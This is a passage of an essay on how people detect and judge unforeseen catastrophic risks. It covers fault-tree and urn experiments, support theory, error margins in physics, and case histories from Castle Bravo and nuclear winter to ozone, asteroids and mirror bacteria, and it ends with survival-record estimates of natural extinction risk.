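Reversibility matters most when mistakes in one direction are much easier to correct than mistakes in the other. In Quiggin's example, if the climate turned out to be less sensitive than scientists believe, people would have spent too much on alternative energy, but they could still burn the fossil fuels left in the ground. If it turned out to be more sensitive, they would have to remove greenhouse gases from the air or offset their effects, which would be costly and uncertain.

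Some disasters happen too quickly for anyone to change course. General resilience can help with these because it protects against a kind of damage, whatever the cause. A food reserve, for example, could feed people after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a crop disease that nobody has yet imagined. The reserve would have to be big enough and survive the disaster, and it would not help if the disaster killed everyone.

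People can also look for what is missing from their lists. Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, proposes a systematic way to do this, using a table of things and their known properties. The Australian conservationist might have drawn up this one:

| | Kills the cactus | Kills native plants | Spreads unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported moth | Yes | | Yes |
| Herbicide | Yes | Yes | |
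| Uprooting by hand | Yes | | |

She would then examine the blank cells for links she had overlooked. The blank cell for the moth and native plants represents the danger missing from her original table. Sinclair-Desgagné calls such a link a seed, because it may lead to further discoveries. Once the conservationist suspects that the moth could eat native plants, for instance, she might ask which other imported insects could eat them.

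Sinclair-Desgagné proves that every seed lies among the blanks. This is not surprising, since an unnoticed link cannot already be marked in the table. The method makes the search orderly, but someone must still work out which blanks correspond to real dangers. A table of 50 technologies and 50 properties has 2,500 cells, and most may be blank. The table also has no column for a property that nobody has conceived of, so it would not have led the early industrialists directly to global warming. Sinclair-Desgagné says that the practical value of the method "remains to be seen".

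## Experiments on how people judge incomplete lists of dangers

Searching for missing dangers helps only if people suspect that their lists have gaps. In experiments, people tend to give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. They can also give a group of dangers too much total weight when each is listed separately.

### Why a car will not start

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system might fail. The failure is at the top, the main causes branch off below it, and each branch can divide into more detailed causes. A branch labelled "all other problems" covers any causes not listed elsewhere.

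In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Its seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and all other problems. The mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

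A fault is just as common when its branch is left out of the diagram. Suppose one group attributes 20 cases to the ignition and 5 to "all other problems". A similar group whose diagram omits the ignition branch should put about 25 cases under "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to such omissions. They put too few cases under "all other problems" and too many under the branches they could still see.

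People also judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. The number of branches may therefore matter more than how fully each one is described, perhaps because people begin by spreading the cases across the branches they see.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also start from the finding that people do not assign all the probability of the missing branches to the catch-all, and consider three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which causes belong under which heading (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

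The remedy depends on why people underestimate what a list leaves out. If the missing causes don't come to mind, it should help to have several people write their own lists before they see the official one. If people trust the fault tree too much, a warning that it is incomplete might be enough. Such trust is often sensible with cars, since a mechanic who draws a fault tree has probably included the common faults, but it is less sensible with a list of global catastrophes, because nobody has seen most of them happen.

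### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published a theory in 1994 that accounts for both mistakes. In support theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

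P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A is a general description that covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can therefore add support but never removes it. Tversky and Koehler, and later Sonnemann and colleagues, found that people's estimates for the parts often add up to more than their estimate for the whole, as Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) note in *Reverse Bayesianism*.

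The following table applies the theory to a simplified car, using invented numbers. On the full list, the battery has a support of 3, the fuel system, ignition and starter have 2 each, and "all other problems" has 1. The short list leaves out the ignition and starter, so the support for "all other problems" should rise to 5. In the last column, it rises only to 2.5 because those two causes are no longer named.

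| Cause | Full list | Short list, judged consistently | Short list, with too little support for the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Fuel system | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Ignition | 20% | | |
| Starter | 20% | | |
| All other problems | 10% | 50% | 33% |

Unpacking can also raise an estimate. Suppose a panel estimates the chance of a global catastrophe this century. "A catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has 9, so the panel says 10 per cent. Somebody then replaces "a catastrophe" with four entries: a pandemic, a nuclear war, an AI disaster and any other catastrophe. If each has a support of 0.5, the panel's estimate rises to 2/11, or 18 per cent, although the panel has learned nothing about the risks.

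Support theory does not establish which estimate is better. The longer list may have reminded the panel of real dangers it had neglected, or it may have made four unlikely scenarios seem more plausible than they are. For car failures, a garage could find out which estimate is more accurate by counting repairs.

### Surprises in the laboratory

Fault-tree experiments compare people who see different lists, whereas Becker and colleagues followed the same people as their list grew. They tested whether people obey reverse Bayesianism, the rule that when a list grows, the possibilities already on it should keep their relative probabilities.

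A surprise in a laboratory experiment should come without warning, and it should affect what participants earn so that they take it seriously. Becker and colleagues worried that doing both might amount to deception, so they ran two versions of their first experiment, with a total of 344 people at two German universities.

Participants watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 balls worth 190. They did not know these numbers, and estimated the probability of each prize. The researchers then emptied a second urn into the first, adding 15 balls worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. In one version, the researchers had said that the original urn held only two prizes, and the new balls did not affect earnings from the first round. In the other, they had warned that balls might be added, and the new balls did affect those earnings.

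The extra balls cut the true probabilities of the old prizes from 40 and 60 to 32 and 48 per cent, but kept their ratio at two to three. On average, participants lowered their estimates by 8 to 10 points for the smaller prize and 11 to 14 for the larger, close to the correct reductions of 8 and 12. In three of the four groups the ratio did not change systematically. In the fourth group, which had heard the warning and then saw the 375-token prize, 61 of 100 people moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, but the average change was less than 0.01.

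Only 68 of 343 participants kept their ratio exactly constant. Most of the others raised or lowered it slightly, so reverse Bayesianism describes the average better than it describes individuals. Participants' scores on a reasoning test were unrelated to how closely they followed the rule.

Before the second urn appeared, 193 participants had heard that new balls might be added, but only 6 of them gave estimates that left any probability for a prize they had not seen. This looks like the neglect in the fault-tree experiments, although the researchers did not ask directly about unseen prizes, and the urn held only two prizes at that point. Participants may have had new prizes in mind without showing it in their probabilities, since those who had heard the warning wanted about 137 tokens to give up their draw, compared with 110 for those who had not.

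Becker and colleagues interpret the higher price as a sign of hope about the unknown. They add that people tend to ask high prices for uncertain gambles when selling them. Participants could not lose money on any ball, so the result is weak evidence about attitudes to unknown dangers.

### Waiting for the next colour

In the second experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. Every urn held 100 marbles in two, three or four colours. After each draw, participants estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour they had seen, and how many were of "any other possible color". The researchers had planned to test 300 people, but the covid-19 pandemic prevented this.

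Again, the ratios between old colours did not change systematically when a new one appeared. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because up to 42 per cent of participants left all their old estimates unchanged. They may have done so because a button let them re-enter their previous answers.

When asked directly, people did at first expect colours they had not yet seen. They then lowered their estimate of the number of marbles in unseen colours by about 0.7 with each draw, and by about 8 more for each colour they discovered. After 30 draws, only a third still thought there might be another colour. Yet 30 draws cannot rule out a rare colour. If one of the urn's 100 marbles were purple, a participant would have a 74 per cent chance of never drawing it (0.99³⁰).

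Half the participants saw four colours in their first urn and the other half saw two. The first group made no more allowance for unseen colours in later urns than the second. Grant and Quiggin's case for precaution relies on people learning from past surprises to expect more, which these participants did not do. Becker and colleagues point out that this may have been rational, since the first urn gave no direct information about the others.

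Becker and colleagues also looked for unpacking. Before a new colour appears, its marbles belong to the catch-all category "any other possible color". If people learned nothing from the draws, their estimates for the new colour and the remaining catch-all should add up to their previous estimate for the catch-all. The sum averaged 1.2 to 1.5 times the previous estimate after the second colour appeared, and 2.2 to 2.3 times after the fourth. They attribute much of this to unpacking, because they expect learning to have less effect as draws accumulate.

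Learning could explain more of it than they allow. Suppose someone starts out thinking that marbles outside three particular colours are equally likely to make up any share of the urn. After drawing ten marbles, all in those three colours, she should estimate the share outside them at 1/12, or 8 per cent. If the eleventh marble is a new colour, she should raise her estimate to 2/13, or 15 per cent. She has good reason to nearly double her estimate, and would even if the new colour first appeared after many more draws. Studies in which people learn nothing between the two estimates are therefore better evidence for unpacking.

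### When old beliefs no longer apply

Another weakness of these experiments is that they cannot distinguish reverse Bayesians from people who ignore what a surprise implies about their old beliefs, because both keep the old ratios. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, registered a follow-up to separate the two. The 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three virtual urns, whose contents could change after the 30th draw from the first urn, the 20th from the second and the 10th from the third. Half the participants also knew that any new mixture would contain five equally common colours. Once they believed the change had happened, they should have abandoned their old ratios and given each colour a probability of 20 per cent.

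*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, reports that people keep the ratios roughly constant when the new world contains elements of the old one. If the whole regime may have changed, they eventually replace their old beliefs with completely different ones. This delay matters for catastrophes, because people may have little time to notice that their old beliefs no longer apply.

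A person can also have good reason to abandon an old ratio when she is unsure of her initial probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that even slight doubt about them can make her appear to break the rule. In his model, she considers several sets of probabilities and uses the one she trusts most. She revises each set by reverse Bayesianism, but a new possibility may lead her to trust a different set, and the ratio then changes abruptly.

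### Error margins in physics and astronomy

Scientists who measure a physical quantity also make an incomplete list of the ways their measurement could be wrong. They calculate an error margin from the sources of error they know about, so if they have missed one, the margin will be too narrow.

Comparing independent measurements of the same quantity can reveal error margins that are too narrow. Estimates of the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding, disagreed by about 20 per cent in the 1990s and by a few per cent in recent years. These disagreements suggest that some of the stated margins were too narrow. But this evidence is observational, and the Hubble constant attracted attention because its measurements conflicted, so it cannot show how often margins are too narrow in general.

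In *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, Hatfield (2022) compares two ways of allowing for unknown errors, using the example of two measurements, −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both standard deviations were right, results this far apart would occur only about one time in 200. The standard method combines the measurements into an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which is smaller than either original one even though the measurements conflict.

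In 1996, the physicist William Press proposed a method that assumes each measurement is either right or completely wrong. With two measurements, both could be right, only the first, only the second, or neither. The method calculates an answer for each case, then averages the answers, weighting each by the probability of its case. If neither measurement is right, the answer is what scientists believed beforehand. In 2018, Bernal and Peacock proposed a method that uses every measurement but assumes that each result may be off by an unknown amount and each margin of error may be the wrong size. It estimates both errors from how much the measurements disagree.

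When Hatfield applied the two methods to three scientific problems, they typically doubled the ordinary margin of uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. The two methods usually differed by only about a factor of ten, which he found comforting. But a policymaker might respond quite differently to a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster than to a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

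These increases come from models of error, not from a count of past mistakes, and they depend on what the models assume. For instance, Hatfield's version of Press's method sets a minimum of 5 per cent for the assumed chance that a measurement is wrong, a limit Hatfield calls partly arbitrary. The calculations fit Bostrom's point about hidden flaws in estimates of tiny risks, but they do not provide a correction factor for other fields.

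### From cars and urns to global catastrophes

Hatfield's methods work best with several independent measurements. Comparing results from two telescopes that observe the same radiation can reveal faults in either instrument, but not a mistake in the physics both rely on. Experts on catastrophic risk have often read the same papers, so their agreement may reveal little about what they have all missed.

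People judging existential risks also lack the feedback that a mechanic gets from seeing whether replacing the battery worked, or that a participant with an urn gets from seeing a new marble every few seconds. They can't observe a series of existential catastrophes to learn how much probability to leave for the next one. They might still learn from smaller disasters, but these may have different causes.

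Knowledge of a subject may not remove these errors, and it could make the unpacking effect worse. A virologist can imagine dozens of ways for a pandemic to start but may think of nuclear war as a single event. Under support theory, specialists would then rate the danger in their own field higher than outsiders do. In the forecasts that Clancy used, biosecurity experts were indeed far more pessimistic than superforecasters. But this may be because the experts know more, or because people who already fear engineered viruses are more likely to study them.

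The experiments do not show whether present estimates of catastrophic risk are too high or too low. A survey that asks about a few named dangers and then "anything else" probably gets too low an estimate for the last item. A survey that asks about twenty scenarios separately and adds up the answers may get too high a total. Researchers could randomly split a group of experts in two and give each half a different survey. The difference between the results would show how much the estimates depend on the wording, but not which half was closer to the truth.

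## Case histories: hazards found late, found in time, or imagined

Experiments with urns and fault trees show how people judge a list of dangers, but not whether listing a real danger makes them safer. Case histories offer some evidence on that. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* examines when scientists first gave a credible warning of each hazard it covers, and what regulators then did or failed to do. One can ask the same questions about global dangers, and also how people found them and whether finding them reduced the risk.

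### Found late: the Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons, roughly twice what its designers had calculated. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) attributes the country's largest nuclear contamination accident to this miscalculation. According to Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon*, the fallout sickened Pacific islanders, drove them into exile and killed a Japanese citizen.

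Scientists already knew that fallout could kill. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) had estimated how many atomic bombs would produce various levels of radiation at the Earth's surface, and compared those levels with a lethal dose. The designers of Bravo therefore faced a known risk but had the wrong figure for the size of the explosion.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject the usual explanation that the designers overlooked a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly failed to realise how much the more common one, lithium-7, would add to the explosion. When these Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern computer programs, lithium-7 made little difference. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own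 programs.

Scientists knew too little about lithium-7 before the test, but this was apparently not what made the forecast wrong. A paper published on the day of the test put the rate of one lithium-7 reaction at about a seventh of the modern value, and by July scientists had raised their estimate more than sixfold, so it is easy to see why people believed the lithium-7 story. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the calculations, perhaps in how they described the behaviour of the bomb's materials, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. They do not publish a figure for lithium-7's share of the explosion, so outsiders have to take part of their result on trust.

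A disaster can prove that a calculation left something out without revealing what it was. For decades, people cited Bravo as a lesson about overlooked reactions, which was probably the wrong lesson.

According to Warrior Maven, the accident prompted serious consideration of a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to in 1963. But the test also increased the danger from nuclear weapons by helping American designers build a powerful hydrogen bomb light enough for an aircraft to carry.

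### Found late: nuclear winter

For almost four decades after 1945, scientists missed nuclear winter as a consequence of nuclear war. They studied the blast, heat and fallout from nuclear weapons and knew that bombs would set cities on fire, but they did not know what the smoke might do to the climate.

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who were studying how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere, realised that smoke from the fires could block much of the sunlight. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated how far temperatures would fall. Scientists had long known that cities burn and that smoke blocks sunlight, but nobody had put the two facts together, which in Sinclair-Desgagné's terms left a blank cell in a table whose rows and columns already existed.

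The estimates have changed several times since. More detailed climate models in the mid-1980s predicted milder cooling. Studies from 2007 onwards again found severe cooling, even after a war between two of the smaller nuclear powers. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years.

It is hard to tell whether the discovery of nuclear winter made nuclear war less likely. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later said that knowing about it had been a great stimulus to act. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 in the 2020s. But the Cold War ended in the same period, and governments had other political and economic reasons to disarm.

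The theory did give governments a new reason not to strike first. Even if a surprise attack destroyed all of the enemy's weapons, smoke from the fires could ruin the attacker's own harvests. This risk can deter only leaders who believe in it, and several countries still have enough warheads to cause such fires.

### Found in time: igniting the atmosphere

Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, physicists asked whether one could destroy the world by accident. An explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more of them, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The hydrogen in the oceans might react similarly. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the head of the American bomb project, had considered this possibility by 1942. Several scientists did the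 calculations, and Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, recalled that they had found such a runaway reaction "incredibly impossible".

Three of the project's scientists summarised the argument in a 1946 report. The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region of air gained more energy from fusion than it lost by radiation. They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even though they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen nuclei react.

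This method explains why the result deserves more trust than the forecast for Bravo, which also came from Los Alamos. Bravo's designers wanted to predict the actual size of an explosion, so any error in the calculation made the forecast wrong. The scientists studying ignition only had to show that the gains would never exceed the losses. They could be quite wrong about the reaction rate and still reach the right conclusion, as long as they had overstated the danger.

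Overestimating the known reactions does not protect against a process nobody has considered. The three scientists acknowledged a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and recommended more work. Their report appeared after the first atomic explosions, so the people who approved those explosions had to rely on earlier calculations.

Popular accounts continued to report the danger after the calculations were done. In 1959 the writer Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but it was slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in 1975. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible.

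If three in a million had been a real estimate, going ahead would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, without counting future generations. The true risk was apparently zero, so the calculations did not make anyone safer, but they gave the project's leaders good grounds to go ahead.

Physicists' reassurances have also been wrong. In 1940 a *Scientific American* article told readers not to worry about explosive nuclear chain reactions, because a French experiment had shown the reaction dying out. The French scientists had warned that this might be true only under their conditions, but most scientists thought it very likely true in general. Five years later, the United States destroyed two cities with bombs that used such reactions.

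A blog post about the article, *Don't Worry*, explains that evidence of safety under known conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change the conditions, if the result also holds when they change, or if the danger requires the thing shown to be impossible. The reasoning went wrong because engineers could change the conditions, by slowing the neutrons or by choosing a material that fast neutrons can split. The argument about the atmosphere was stronger because it covered every temperature a bomb might reach. Physicists later had to give similar assurances about particle colliders.

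### Found in time: the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed unusually safe when chemists introduced them as refrigerants around 1930, because they don't catch fire or poison people. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear signal for action to 1974, but acknowledges that scientists may have missed earlier clues. That year, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

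The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this ozone hole, because the calculations had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, before scientists had established what caused the hole, and later agreed to phase them out. In 2023 a panel backed by the United Nations expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

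CFCs are the clearest of these cases in which knowledge reduced a global danger. The circumstances were favourable because only a few companies made CFCs, they were able to develop substitutes, and the damage built up slowly enough for people to measure it and respond.

People were also lucky. Crutzen, who had studied ozone before he worked on nuclear winter, pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought that if industry had happened to use bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s. Molina and Rowland's warning might have come too late.

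### Found in time: asteroids

Scientists began to take the danger from asteroids much more seriously after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across that come near the Earth. It reached this target by about 2011.

Ord shows in *The Precipice* how much the searches changed the estimate. He puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of these asteroids, and none of them is going to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Only the other 5 per cent still pose a threat, so the risk for the next century is:

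0.05 × 1/6,000 = 1/120,000

The surveys made the estimate twenty times smaller by improving astronomers' knowledge, while the asteroids' orbits stayed the same. They resemble a search of Bostrom's cave that finds no lion in most of its chambers. If astronomers find an asteroid on course for the Earth, engineers may be able to deflect it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. The same skill could in principle be misused to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

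Asteroids are unusually easy to catalogue. Astronomers can estimate how many they have missed from the share of asteroids found in a new search that were already known. This method does not work for possible catastrophes in general, because they are not a fixed population of similar objects.

### Found before it exists: mirror-image bacteria

Scientists have also described the danger of mirror-image bacteria, which nobody can yet create. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror-image bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms.

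The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* says that most scientists who had considered a mirror organism thought it would be harmless because it would interact so little with ordinary life. BBC Science Focus reports that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

The limited interaction turned out to be the reason for concern. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so the defences of people, animals and plants might not work properly against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit populations of ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. Its main disadvantage would be that it could feed on fewer of the nutrients around it.

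In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had hoped to see such organisms created one day, but their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. This reversal makes their warning more credible. Some of them, writing in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, described themselves as passionate defenders of free research. They estimated that no one would be able to create a mirror bacterium for at least a decade.

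Not everyone accepts that the danger is so great. In a 2025 news report, the American Association of Immunologists quoted Dr Perrin, an immunologist, who thought the warning included too little about how the immune system could respond and about the many drugs available. British scientific advisers noted that mirror molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on the news site kz24.news.

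These are serious objections, because the whole case rests on inference from ordinary bacteria and from isolated mirror molecules. Nobody can observe a complete mirror bacterium without first creating the danger. But Perrin's point about drugs mainly concerns human patients. People could not treat every wild plant and animal, so effective drugs would not remove the threat to ecosystems and crops.

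The larger dispute is about how much research to restrict. Before a conference in Manchester in September 2025, Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life* reported that some people wanted scientists to abandon the goal of creating mirror life, while others thought research could continue safely under restrictions. A commentary in *Nature* that September, listed in *Mirror Life* (2025), was about whether scientists should stop even studying mirror-image molecules.

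Few people seem to want that, because mirror molecules may make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* draws the line at technologies that help something copy itself. But some useful tools might also bring a complete mirror organism closer. If regulators restrict only the last step, researchers lose little, but everyone has to stop in time. If regulators also restrict the earlier steps, the margin of safety is wider, but medicine may lose more.

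A ban on the organism alone would fit Gardiner's conditions for maximin well, because people would give up little by never creating it. His argument weakens as the ban extends to research with medical value.

The actual restrictions have mostly been on funding. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders will not fund research aimed at creating mirror life, or want the work they support to avoid enabling it. The British funder UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life, according to kz24.news. The White House may also be preparing limits, but the report in РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя* is tentative.

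The warning has already changed what some scientists do. Nautilus' *What to Know About Mirror Life* noted in September 2025 that some researchers who had considered making mirror organisms had stopped such work. According to BBC Science Focus, no group is known to be actively trying to create one. Yet the World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), writes that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. Both accounts may be true if WHO is counting work on the enabling technologies. Publicity could also attract people who want to cause harm, but governments have several years to agree on controls.

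### How many precautions were needless?

Critics of precaution often argue that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 alleged examples. The review first appeared as a journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

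They collected the cases from publications and from interviews with experts, then checked each one against scientific reviews. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", which they take to mean 67 to 95 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. Counting the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

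| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
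| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The real risks include global warming and ozone depletion, which critics had called exaggerated. The other three false alarms led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned.

The swine flu case shows why sensible people can raise a false alarm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. Experts believed that such a strain had always led to a major epidemic, so they advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country.

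About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme. By mid-December it had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, six of them fatal. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people, and the expected epidemic did not occur.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, and some members thought that distributing the vaccine after those signs appeared would take too long. They had reason to worry, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before large outbreaks began. Still, the government could have prepared to deliver the stored vaccine quickly. Storing it would not have avoided most of the preparation costs, but it would have spared 40 million people the risk of side effects.

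Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid justified precautions. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the original article's criteria for classifying cases label many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, the article sometimes treats deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or a claimed statistical association as proof of a cause. Such criteria could hide false alarms even if there were many.

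Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main conclusion. The share of false alarms depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. Among the other 32, in which they reached a clear verdict on the danger, 4 were false alarms, or about 13 per cent. If all the unsettled risks turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on every one, there would be 36 false alarms in 64 cases, or 56 per cent. The true share could lie anywhere in between, or outside that range if Cox is right about the real risks.

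The definition also leaves out some harmful alarms. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated because of the false claim that the vaccine caused autism, but this does not count as a false alarm because regulators never restricted the vaccine. Counting false alarms also shows little about how much harm they did. A needless warning label does far less harm than a needless ban on a technology that would have saved many lives.

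### The cases missing from the record

The 88 cases are not a random sample of precautions. Most came from a few books and articles, written mainly by critics of regulation. These critics chose regulations they thought unnecessary, so the proportion of false alarms among all precautions could be higher or lower than 4 in 88.

The European Environment Agency's collection had the opposite bias. Every case in its first volume was a real danger that people had failed to act on despite early warnings. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Comparing the number of cases in the two collections therefore doesn't show which mistake is more common.

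The record of global dangers has a more basic gap, because a catastrophe that ended civilisation would leave no historians to describe it. Imagine 100 planets, each with a civilisation that has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed by a danger it has not foreseen. On average, 50 civilisations survive, and historians in each can write that theirs has overcome every danger so far. Surviving historians would write the same thing if the chance of destruction were only 1 per cent.

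The record is much more reliable for smaller disasters, because people who lived through events such as Bravo or the 1976 vaccination programme could report what had happened. Past cases may therefore show fairly well how often people overlook local dangers, but they cannot directly show how often such oversights end a civilisation.

Suspected hazards that turn out to be harmless disappear from the record for a different reason. A scientist may worry about an experiment, rule out the danger with an afternoon's calculation and never mention it again. People remember the worry about igniting the atmosphere because it concerned the end of the world and involved famous physicists, but they have presumably forgotten many others.

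Suppose scientists suspect 100 dangers, of which 10 are real. If historians write about all 10 real dangers but only 5 of the 90 false alarms, two-thirds of the suspicions in their books will be correct, compared with one in ten overall. Readers of these books would take new suspicions too seriously. A critic's collection of false alarms would have the opposite effect.

Investigating every suspicion thoroughly would also take a lot of work. Another post on the blog that discussed the 1940 article suggests working backwards from a way the world could end to what would have to happen first. If researchers can show that some necessary step is impossible, they can dismiss every scenario that depends on it. The argument about the atmosphere worked this way, because any fire that spread as the physicists imagined would have had to gain more energy than it lost.

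Historians could correct part of the bias by choosing cases before they know the outcomes. They might list every warning of a global danger published in scientific journals in a given year, then check 20 years later which dangers proved real and what people had done about them. The list for 2024 would include the warning about mirror bacteria. But if people never create these bacteria, historians may still be unable to tell whether they avoided a catastrophe or gave up a harmless experiment.

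## Estimates of the danger that nobody has identified

A long enough record of survival sets an upper limit on plausible estimates of the danger from nature, including natural dangers that nobody has described. Such a record is more informative than the example of the 100 planets suggests, where the surviving historians could not tell whether their world was safe or had been lucky. No comparable record exists for future technology, so the few people who have estimated its unforeseen dangers numerically have relied mostly on judgement.

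### Humanity's survival record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They assume that over this time nature posed a constant risk of extinction, μ, each year. The chance of surviving for t years is then:

P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If μ were high, humanity would have been extraordinarily lucky to survive this long. The table shows how much luck survival would have required at three values of μ, both for our species and for the genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old.

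| Yearly risk of natural extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of surviving 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in a million | practically none |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 10% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude from how long our species has survived that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the longer survival record of the whole genus Homo is used, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

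These limits can be calculated without a list of natural hazards. If an undiscovered process in space or deep in the Earth could wipe out humanity, our ancestors lived with it too, so the limits already include it.

### Allowing for lucky survivors

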